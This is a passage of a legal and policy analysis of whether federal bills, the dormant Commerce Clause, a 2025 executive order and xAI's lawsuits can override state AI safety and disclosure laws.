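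In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie warned that the draft put at risk state laws protecting artists, children online and civil rights. The warning is fair for artists, since the draft would block the California law on training data. It is overstated for most child-safety and civil-rights laws, which usually regulate products and their use, although rules that extend to training would be vulnerable. ARI's view softened after the sponsors revised their proposal, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

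The sponsors had one good answer to the charge that they were freezing the law. Houchin said the June draft would keep Congress engaged as the technology evolved, presumably because the override would expire after three years and members would have to vote again. The FRONTIER Act's override would be permanent, so that answer no longer applies. The act instead requires the Department of Commerce to review the minimum standards for frameworks every year and update them as it sees fit. An agency can move faster than Congress, but only if the administration wants it to, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. If the department let its standards fall behind, states could do little on these subjects.

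Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a useful test. The June draft fails it on training data, where it appears to offer no replacement for the California law. The FRONTIER Act does better, because its audits, registration and emergency orders together go further than anything in SB 53. To meet the test fully, it would still need to keep state rules in force until the federal ones begin and let states regulate developers below the federal thresholds.

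### After the midterms

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's latest action was its referral to two House committees on July 23. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election result to leave the patchwork of state AI laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard.

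Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January, so Cruz will no longer decide when the Senate Commerce Committee votes on AI bills. The House Democrats' AI commission will also matter more. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the commission's June statement, which found the Obernolte-Trahan draft inadequate. But Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and Democrats cannot override a veto without many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

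A bare moratorium now looks very unlikely to pass. Trump is also unlikely to sign a bill that imposes strict federal duties and leaves every state law in force. If Congress acts before 2029, the result will probably resemble the FRONTIER Act more than the House's 2025 text, and Democrats will have more power to demand an end date or a narrower list of state laws to override. Until Congress acts, no federal AI statute stops a state from enforcing the test law.

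## How courts can strike down state laws when Congress has not acted

A developer could ask a court to strike down the test law under the Constitution alone, by arguing that it violates the dormant Commerce Clause. This doctrine limits state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. Courts inferred it from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, and it applies even when Congress has left that power unused, or "dormant".

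### Where the rule comes from

Before the Constitution, Rhode Island put special taxes on New England rum, Connecticut charged duties on goods from other states, and Virginia taxed ships from other states. The Constitution let Congress end such practices, but the Commerce Clause does not mention what states may do when Congress has not acted. In 1824 Chief Justice John Marshall saw "great force" in the argument that the clause by itself barred some state laws. By 1880 the Supreme Court had held that states could not build up local trade by burdening businesses from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), now the leading case, the Court placed this ban on discrimination at the "very core" of the doctrine that the clause itself limits state laws.

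Several justices have criticised the dormant Commerce Clause because it does not appear in the Constitution's text, although some of them would find a ban on discrimination in other clauses. Congress can authorise a state law that the doctrine would otherwise forbid, or preempt one that the courts have upheld.

### Three tests

A state law usually fails if it favours local businesses over competitors from other states. In the 1970s Mississippi refused to let a company sell milk from its Louisiana plant, because Louisiana had not agreed to accept Mississippi's milk in return. Mississippi had found nothing wrong with the milk. The Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976), which *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) recounts. To save a discriminatory law, a state must show that the law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no neutral rule would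 work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

The second test concerns state control of business that takes place wholly outside the state. In the 1930s New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price. To stop dealers from buying cheaper milk in Vermont, it banned the sale of out-of-state milk unless the farmer had received New York's minimum. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court held that New York could not regulate the price of milk bought in another state. Lawyers call this limit "extraterritoriality" and disagree about how much of it still applies.

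The third test applies to laws that treat local and outside businesses alike. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, partly to protect the reputation of the state's growers. The company would have had to spend $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need, and the Court found Arizona's interest too slight to justify the expense.

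Challengers rarely win under *Pike*. Courts have been strictest about state rules for trucks and trains, such as the Illinois mudflap law, because a vehicle crossing the country cannot easily change its equipment at each state line.

### The pork case

In 2018 about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, and from the offspring of those pigs. The ban applies wherever the farm is. Californians eat 13% of the pork consumed in the United States, and almost all the pork they eat comes from hogs born in other states, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*.

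Two farm groups sued. They conceded that Proposition 12 did not discriminate, since it held California farmers to the same standard. They argued instead that precedents such as *Baldwin* created an "almost per se" ban on state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere, and that the law failed the *Pike* test. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (Barnett and Blackman, 2023) reprints parts of the opinions that set out the alleged costs. New housing and lost productivity would cost farmers $290 million to $348 million, and raising a pig would cost 9.2% more. Meat from one pig also goes to many states, so a farmer might have to follow California's rule for a pig eaten mostly elsewhere.

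All nine justices rejected the "almost per se" ban. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Baldwin* and the later cases concerned states trying to deprive outside businesses of a price advantage. Almost every state law affects people beyond the state's borders, so a ban on such effects would threaten many ordinary laws. Denning (2023) concluded in a paper on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* that extraterritoriality was "dead". This slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court distinguished Proposition 12 from laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside a state.

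The farm groups also lost on *Pike*, by five votes to four. The five justices who ruled against them disagreed about whether the complaint described a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and about whether judges could weigh that burden against the benefits of Proposition 12.

| Justices | Substantial burden? | Can judges weigh it? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
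| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in general | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return it to the lower court |

Five justices thought Proposition 12 substantially burdened interstate commerce, and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits, but only four held both views. Those four would have told the lower court to consider whether the farm groups had a valid claim, rather than strike down the law themselves.

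Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position matters most for AI. She thought judges could not weigh Californians' moral objection to cruelty against farmers' costs in dollars. The main benefits of an AI safety law would be fewer deaths and less property damage, which courts and regulators often compare with costs. Barrett might therefore be willing to weigh an AI law's benefits against its costs, and she and the four dissenters would then form a majority for letting a strong complaint go forward. A state might then find a law with a moral purpose easier to defend than one with a practical purpose.

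The *Pike* balance probably still applies to neutral laws, though a challenger would likely need more than evidence of higher costs. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a separate opinion that a *Pike* claim does not fail just because the challenger has not alleged discrimination, and the four dissenters agreed. The Congressional Research Service, however, thinks future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will apply the balance.

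### Drug prices and later rulings

Minnesota barred manufacturers from raising the price of a generic drug by more than 15% in a year or 40% over three years, if the increase also came to more than $30 for a month's supply. Most manufacturers are outside Minnesota and sell to out-of-state national wholesalers, which resell to pharmacies. According to the O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing*, a manufacturer was liable if a drug whose price had risen too much reached a Minnesota patient, even if the manufacturer had done everything it could to keep its drugs out of the state. A manufacturer that withdrew its drugs to avoid the law but kept its Minnesota licence faced a $500,000 penalty.

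In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled for the manufacturers. *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (Kobes, 2025) gave the example of a Colorado manufacturer that sells to a New Jersey distributor. Minnesota admitted it could penalise the manufacturer for the price of that sale if the drugs later reached Minnesota. The court held that a state may not control the price of a sale wholly outside its borders, even if the law does not discriminate, so on its reading *Baldwin* is still good law after the pork case.

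Minnesota argued in its *Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* (2025) that the ruling conflicted with the pork case and with decisions in two other circuits. The Eighth Circuit denied the petition in a two-sentence order (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). In September, a federal judge in Illinois reached the opposite result, refusing to block that state's law on generic drug prices (Kendall, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The manufacturers appealed to the Seventh Circuit, and the two sides were still filing briefs in July 2026 (Georgetown Law, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*).

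States have done better in cases that did not involve prices. In October 2025 the First Circuit upheld a Massachusetts ban much like Proposition 12 (summarised in Casemine's *Evenhanded Pork Sales Bans Survive*), and the producers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld California rules that deny a cardroom licence to anyone who owns more than 1% of a casino business (Bress 2025, *Flynt v. Bonta*). The plaintiffs wanted to invest in casinos in other states, but the court held that the rules did not violate the dormant Commerce Clause.

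The Eighth Circuit's ruling would help an AI company most if a state tried to control the prices the company charged customers in other states. It might also help a developer whose model reached a state only through other companies, since the supply chain would be much like the one in the Minnesota case. But the court tied its holding to prices, and it is unclear whether the court would extend the same rule to safety duties.

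### Websites and location

In the 1990s, courts often treated the internet as a place without borders. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge used the dormant Commerce Clause to strike down a New York law that restricted the online distribution of adult material. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on executive preemption, the decision depended on the fact that a website at the time could not tell a reader in New York from a reader in Ohio, so it had to follow New York's rule for everyone.

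Websites can now usually tell where their visitors are. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to check users' ages, and recognised how much the internet had changed since its early rulings. The essay argues that these changes undermine *Pataki*, because a company can use location data and access controls to follow different rules in different states.

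*Paxton* supports the argument only indirectly, because it concerned free speech and did not apply the dormant Commerce Clause. The essay, not the Court, supplied the examples of tools for adjusting a service by location. But *Pataki* was a single trial court's decision, and a judge today would probably want evidence that a company could not separate its users by state.

### The case against state AI laws

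The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, thinks several state AI laws are vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make the firm's case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They would let states punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, within their borders, but leave regulation of the national market for models to Congress. They mainly criticized New York's RAISE Act (which the governor had not yet signed), a California bill on automated decisions and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

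Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have fewer ways to avoid a state's rules than pork producers do. Four justices noted that pork producers could follow California's standard for all their pigs, keep separate herds, or stop selling in California. A developer that releases an open model, which anyone can download and run, cannot keep it out of New York. The developer may also be unable to cover compliance costs by raising prices, because many people use AI models for free. Perault and Ramaswamy add that the laws would do little for safety, since a malicious developer could complete every required procedure and still release a dangerous product.

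Some of this argument is out of date. New York's original act could have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act follows California's disclosure rules. The cost to small companies, which Perault and Ramaswamy stress, is also a weaker objection to the current frontier laws, because they place their heaviest duties on large developers.

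Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious. The law firm wrote the memo for the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for technology start-ups. The firm considers states fairly safe when they regulate AI that a company develops, deploys or sells inside the state, and less safe when they regulate development elsewhere that has little local effect. It expects a *Pike* claim to be strongest where a company can neither leave the state's market nor make a separate product for it, and thinks the claim is unlikely to succeed where the company can block or adjust its service by location.

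The memo and the a16z article both say that a majority in the pork case found the burden too small, but only four justices held that view. The error favours the states, so a challenger starts in a somewhat better position than its own side has claimed.

Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, wants to go beyond the three tests. In his paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, he proposes an "obstruction doctrine" under which a state law would be unconstitutional if it did any of the following:

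- closed off access to a national market
- split up a subject that needs one national rule
- hindered a sustained federal initiative, even if no statute conflicted with the state law

Frazier traces the idea to *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused because it thought existing transport was sufficient. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck because Washington was preventing competition, not making its roads safer. The Court also found that Washington had made a decision that belonged to the federal government and had defeated Congress's purpose in helping to pay for the highway. Frazier turns these three objections into his three rules.

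For AI, Frazier argues mainly that frontier models need a single national rule, and that New York's RAISE Act fills a gap that Congress should fill. His best precedent is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), which concerned a state limit of 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars per train. Railways ran much longer trains in other states, so they had to break them up before entering Arizona and reassemble them after leaving. The Court struck down the limit although Congress had declined to set one of its own.

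No court has adopted the obstruction doctrine by that name. Frazier accepts that it needs more supporting cases, and he addresses the objection that *Buck* was a dormant Commerce Clause case, which the pork ruling may have weakened. He replies that the Court questioned only whether judges could balance moral benefits against economic costs. But the Court also set apart the older cases on trucks and trains, writing that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." Frazier would have to persuade judges that AI models are more like railways than pork. His second rule would also revive much of the "almost per se" ban that all nine justices rejected, because a judge who thought a subject needed a single national rule could strike down a neutral state law without measuring its burden.

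Unlike Frazier and a16z, the Harvard Law Review essay argues that a "patchwork" of state laws is a normal result of federalism, not a constitutional injury. Challengers would have to show that a law favours local companies, is impractical to follow, or imposes costs far greater than its benefits. The essay finds little evidence that existing state AI laws do any of this. It is more persuasive about the law than about the technology, because companies can adjust some parts of an AI product by state far more easily than others.

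### A model trained once

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make the strongest technical argument for a national rule in an R Street Institute article. A developer trains a large model once, at enormous cost, and people in every state use it. They argue that even the richest laboratories cannot afford to train it separately for two sets of state standards. A small change in training can also affect the model's answers everywhere, whereas one state's rules for growing a crop do not change how it grows elsewhere.

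A company can vary some of what it builds around a model from state to state without retraining the model. A chatbot company can show a warning only to users in Utah, refuse certain requests from Texas, or turn off a feature in Illinois. It can also give the model different instructions, or filter its answers differently, depending on the user's location. Some users will get around these measures by disguising where they are.

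A rule about training data is different. If California barred developers from training on certain biological data, a company could not remove that knowledge from its model each time a Californian logged in. It could train a second model, try to remove the knowledge from a copy, stop serving California, or follow California's rule for everyone. Most companies would probably choose the cheapest option, and for many rules that would mean complying nationwide.

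The pork producers made the same kind of argument about a pig whose meat people eat in several states. The Court did not create a separate constitutional rule for them, but the argument helped persuade five justices that the burden was substantial. Courts should therefore consider the fact that a company trains a model only once as part of the *Pike* balance, where it could be strong evidence against a state law that dictates how companies train models.

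### The test law under the three tests

The test law easily passes the discrimination test. It applies to every frontier developer, wherever it is based, and if California passed it, much of the burden would fall on Californian companies. The law should also pass the test if it were enacted by Illinois, which has far fewer frontier developers. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations, although every producer it affected was from another state. A state's law would risk failing the test if it exempted local companies or accepted safety audits only from firms with an office in the state.

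A developer could argue under the second test that the state is regulating work done in Texas or Washington. That argument is weak if the company offers its model in the state, because the test law requires information about a product that residents use and does not set prices for out-of-state sales or control how the company trains its model. Requiring a report about an incident at an out-of-state laboratory is harder to justify, but the state could argue that stolen model weights might endanger its residents too.

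The test law would be most vulnerable if applied to a company with no real connection to the state. If California used SB 53 to fine a developer that trained a model in Texas, used it only there and had no customers in California, a court would probably block the fine. The law would remain in force against companies that do business in California, much as the Minnesota ruling left the drug law in place for manufacturers that sold directly into that state. California could avoid the problem by copying New York's territorial clause.

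This example applies the *Pike* test to invented figures. It assumes that ten large developers each spend $2 million a year on their frameworks and reports, and that an AI catastrophe would cost the country $100 billion, of which $12 billion would fall on California, in line with its share of the population. The table compares the test law with a stricter rule on training data that costs each developer $250 million a year. The calculation counts only benefits to Californians because the *Pike* test uses local benefits.

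| | Test law | Rule on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost per year | $20 million | $2.5 billion |
| California's loss in one catastrophe | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe needed to cover the cost | 1 in 600 | About 1 in 5 |

The test law would cover its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by one in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether publishing safety frameworks lowers the chance by that much, and Perault and Ramaswamy would say it does not. But the challenger must show that the burden is "clearly excessive", so this uncertainty favours the state.

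A court might never reach the comparison, because it would first ask whether the test law substantially burdens interstate commerce. For a company above SB 53's threshold, $2 million is at most 0.4% of revenue, and publishing a framework does not stop anyone from selling a model. Perault and Ramaswamy object that a company cannot publish a framework for New York alone. That is true, but letting people in Ohio read the same document costs almost nothing.

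The stricter rule could lose in court because, to justify its cost, it would have to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, which is implausible unless the danger is already very high. If companies followed the rule nationwide, people in other states would also have to use a model that California had shaped. The four dissenters in the pork case wanted courts to consider burdens like these. A shutdown order or a cap on recursive self-improvement, which California's governor has proposed, would face the same objection, although the state could argue that preventing a disaster justified a very large burden.

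The Congressional Research Service noted that the pork case did not settle what courts should do when two states' laws conflict. The current frontier laws do not conflict in this way. But if one state required developers to publish details of their security measures and another banned publishing them because they might help thieves, no single document could satisfy both laws. A developer would then have a much stronger *Pike* claim against at least one of them.

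## The 2025 executive order and the lawsuits against state AI laws

A court can strike down a state AI law only after somebody sues. In December 2025, with the moratorium stalled in Congress, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The department has since backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota. Colorado repealed its law before a judge ruled on it, and that is the closest the administration has come to vetoing a state AI law.

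### What the order directs

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he complained that fifty different sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate business beyond their borders. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

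Section 2 of the order sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The next six sections assign tasks to federal officials.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy | January 10, 2026 |
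| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws, and laws to refer to the Task Force | March 11, 2026 |
| 5 | Commerce and other agencies | Tie some broadband money, and possibly other grants, to states' AI laws | March 11, 2026, for broadband |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
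| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state rules that alter a model's "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend a preemption statute to Congress | None |

Under section 8, the advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, AI data centres or the state's own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, so the Task Force may still challenge a child safety law if it can find a legal ground.

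Almost any AI regulation could conflict with a policy this broad, so choosing which state laws to challenge is a political decision, much like a minister's decision to use a veto. Unlike the minister, the Task Force must then persuade a judge that the law is illegal.

### Why the order leaves state law in force

The Supremacy Clause does not mention executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal officials, and it can change other people's legal duties only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the President that power. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) concludes that the December order lacks the force of law and has no effect until agencies act on it.

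The Supreme Court applied this principle against a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate. An international court ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and about fifty others, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused because Medellín had raised the issue too late under its own rules. The Supreme Court sided with Texas 6–3 because Congress had not given the President power to override the state's rules. Trump's order has an even weaker claim to displace state law, because it rests on a policy that Congress has declined to enact, whereas Bush was trying to carry out a treaty obligation.

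David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could rely on its authority over interstate commerce, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit, replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". A more basic problem with Sacks's argument is that the Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress, not the President.

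A developer that stopped sending incident reports to California when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 could not use the order as a defence if the state sued for a penalty. Another law firm's alert, Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, therefore advises companies to plan to keep complying with state AI laws. The firm also doubts that the agencies will find a legal basis for broad preemption.

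### The Task Force and the missing review

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, one day before the deadline, in a memo to all department employees (the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). The order suggests three grounds for the Task Force's lawsuits. A state law might unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, existing federal regulations might preempt it, or it might be "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment.

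Section 3 of the executive order does not require the Commerce Department to refer a state law before the Justice Department sues, and in April the Justice Department joined the Colorado case without a referral. Lawyers had at first expected a slower sequence. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says that the Commerce Department would have to refer a law, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a court would have to grant an injunction (an order to stop enforcing the law). The Task Force had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* appeared, and the law firm thought the Task Force was partly waiting for the Commerce review.

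The Commerce Department appears never to have published its review, so there seems to be no official list of "onerous" state laws. The department missed the March 11 deadline and had announced nothing by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). In June the Washington Legal Foundation wrote that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. A separate notice on broadband money, which was supposed to penalise the states named in the review, had still not been issued in late September (Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026)).

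The missing review has weakened other parts of the order. The FCC's deadline does not start until Commerce identifies the laws, and a state cannot tell whether SB 53 or a law like it would cost it money. Missed deadlines are common, and nothing public shows that Commerce delayed on purpose, but some in the administration may prefer the uncertainty because a published list would give states something specific to rebut.

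### Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or another important opportunity. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, disability and similar characteristics.

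Trump argues in the order that such a law could make AI models produce false results. Suppose a bank's model accurately predicts who will repay a loan, but rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often. To avoid liability, the developer might adjust the scores, making them less accurate. Supporters of the law could answer that it required only reasonable care and covered only unlawful discrimination. They could add that a model can be accurate on average and still treat individuals unfairly, for instance by marking down everyone from a poor neighbourhood. Both concerns are reasonable, and how much accuracy a company would have had to sacrifice would have depended on how the state enforced the law.

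xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. Its claims included free speech. On April 24 the Justice Department intervened, which made the federal government a party to the case. It relied only on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, under which a state can almost never treat people differently because of their race. The Colorado law contained an obvious target for this argument. It did not count as discrimination the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Supreme Court had ended most race-conscious university admissions in 2023, so a claim against that exemption was a serious one.

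The department did not use the first two grounds in Trump's order, interstate commerce and existing federal regulations. The reason may be partly procedural. A provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private lawsuit about the denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex, but it does not cover free speech or commerce claims.

xAI and Colorado then agreed to pause enforcement, and the legislature repealed the law and replaced it. By July, when Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described federal officials still criticising the Colorado law, the repeal had already happened. No court had decided whether the law was constitutional.

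### Minnesota

Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification" on May 7, 2026. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The ban was supported by 197 of the 198 legislators who voted, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The office also cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

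xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. Its only legal theory was the First Amendment, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a lawyer's record of the case, shows. The company argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is "overbroad", meaning that it covers too much lawful expression along with the images the state may prohibit. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Such a statement gives a judge the government's views without making it a party.

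To block a law while a case continues, a company normally has to show that it will probably win and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request for an emergency order in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). He wrote that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and that this delay suggested the harm was not immediate.

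On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted for the whole lawsuit. He relied again on the delay and found that the public interest "steeply" favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so the ruling left the First Amendment question open.

xAI appealed the same day. The company disputed that it had delayed, and told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). That second point cuts both ways, because a ban on something the tool already refuses to do should cost xAI little. xAI had a better argument from precedent. The Supreme Court has treated even a short loss of free speech rights as irreparable harm, so a few months' delay should arguably matter less than it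 would in a dispute over money.

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked the law during the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying a CBS report. The judges may have thought xAI was likely to win, since courts usually consider that before granting this kind of relief. But an unexplained order is weak evidence of how they will rule after full argument.

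### California's training data law

xAI has also challenged AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. The company argues that the law compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A federal trial judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a July 2026 filing, reported in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California defended the refusal by arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

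This case matters most for the frontier safety laws because AB 2013, like those laws, requires disclosure. A ruling that a state cannot make a developer describe its training data would give companies a strong argument against having to describe their safety precautions. A ruling for California would give the safety laws only limited support, because a list of datasets is more plainly factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

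The table compares what the plaintiffs argued in the three cases with what the courts decided.

| Case | Grounds pleaded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, algorithmic discrimination | xAI: several, including free speech. Federal government: equal protection only | Agreed pause, then repeal; no ruling on the constitution |
| Minnesota, nudification | Free speech | Trial judge refused twice to block the law, without deciding the free speech claim; appeals court blocked it without giving reasons |
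| California, training data | Compelled speech, trade secrets | Trial judge refused to block the law; xAI appealed |

### Litigation as a substitute for a veto

Unlike a veto, which cancels a state law for everyone, a lawsuit may protect only the company that brings it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges should not grant broader relief than the plaintiffs need. xAI's July motion asked the Minnesota judge to stop the state from enforcing the ban against xAI. If the appeals court granted the same request, Minnesota could still enforce the ban against other companies. The federal government could probably win a broader order by suing in its own name, because it would be challenging the state's enforcement against anyone.

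The federal government can bring preemption claims itself, as it did against Arizona's immigration law, but for a free speech claim the Justice Department may need a willing company to sue first. Free speech rights belong to the companies, and in 1980 a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General could not sue Philadelphia over violations of residents' constitutional rights without a statute allowing it. So far, xAI has brought all three of these cases.

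Litigation is also slower and less certain than a veto. Minnesota's ban was in force for two months before the appeals court stopped it, and the state could still win. An Indian or Canadian cabinet with a veto would not have had to show irreparable harm or justify waiting until July.

Colorado is the best evidence that a lawsuit can work like a veto. The state gave up its law within about three months of xAI's complaint, and the federal government never had to prove its case. Legislators also knew about the wider threat. *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*, a memo by the Colorado General Assembly's staff, notes that Trump's order singled out the state's law and relays experts' view that the order creates administrative obstacles for states but will probably be challenged in court.

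The lawsuit put pressure on Colorado but deserves only part of the credit, because the state was already trying to change the law. Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the law when he signed it and asked the legislature to revise it. In 2025, before Trump's order or xAI's suit, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on changes.

A state with doubts about its law may also save money by repealing it before the final judgment in a lawsuit. A company that wins a constitutional case against a state can usually recover its legal fees. But in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who had won only a preliminary injunction could not recover fees after Virginia repealed the law they were challenging.

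Other states have not been easily deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published six months after the order, reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Minnesota passed its ban almost unanimously two weeks after the federal government joined the Colorado case, and Illinois enacted its safety law in July. The threat of litigation seems to work best when a law already has influential critics within the state.

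States can also act without passing new AI laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. A state does not need an AI statute to accuse a company of misleading people, so developers could still face state lawsuits even if the Task Force defeated every AI-specific law.

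### The test law and compelled speech

Free speech is probably the best ground for a suit against the test law, since the law's Commerce Clause and preemption problems are minor. The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and both of the law's duties compel a developer to speak. Under section 4 of Trump's order, the Commerce review must identify laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment.

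Courts are fairly lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio said he also had to tell them that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court agreed, because the state required only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about his services and the requirement was not unduly burdensome. If a court decides that a disclosure rule falls outside this category, it may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states usually fail to do.

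The duty to report incidents fits *Zauderer* fairly well. Whether someone stole a model's weights is a question of fact, and the developer sends the report to a state office without having to publish it. Companies already report workplace deaths, chemical spills and data breaches to governments. A court that struck down the duty to report AI incidents would have to explain why those other duties are still valid.

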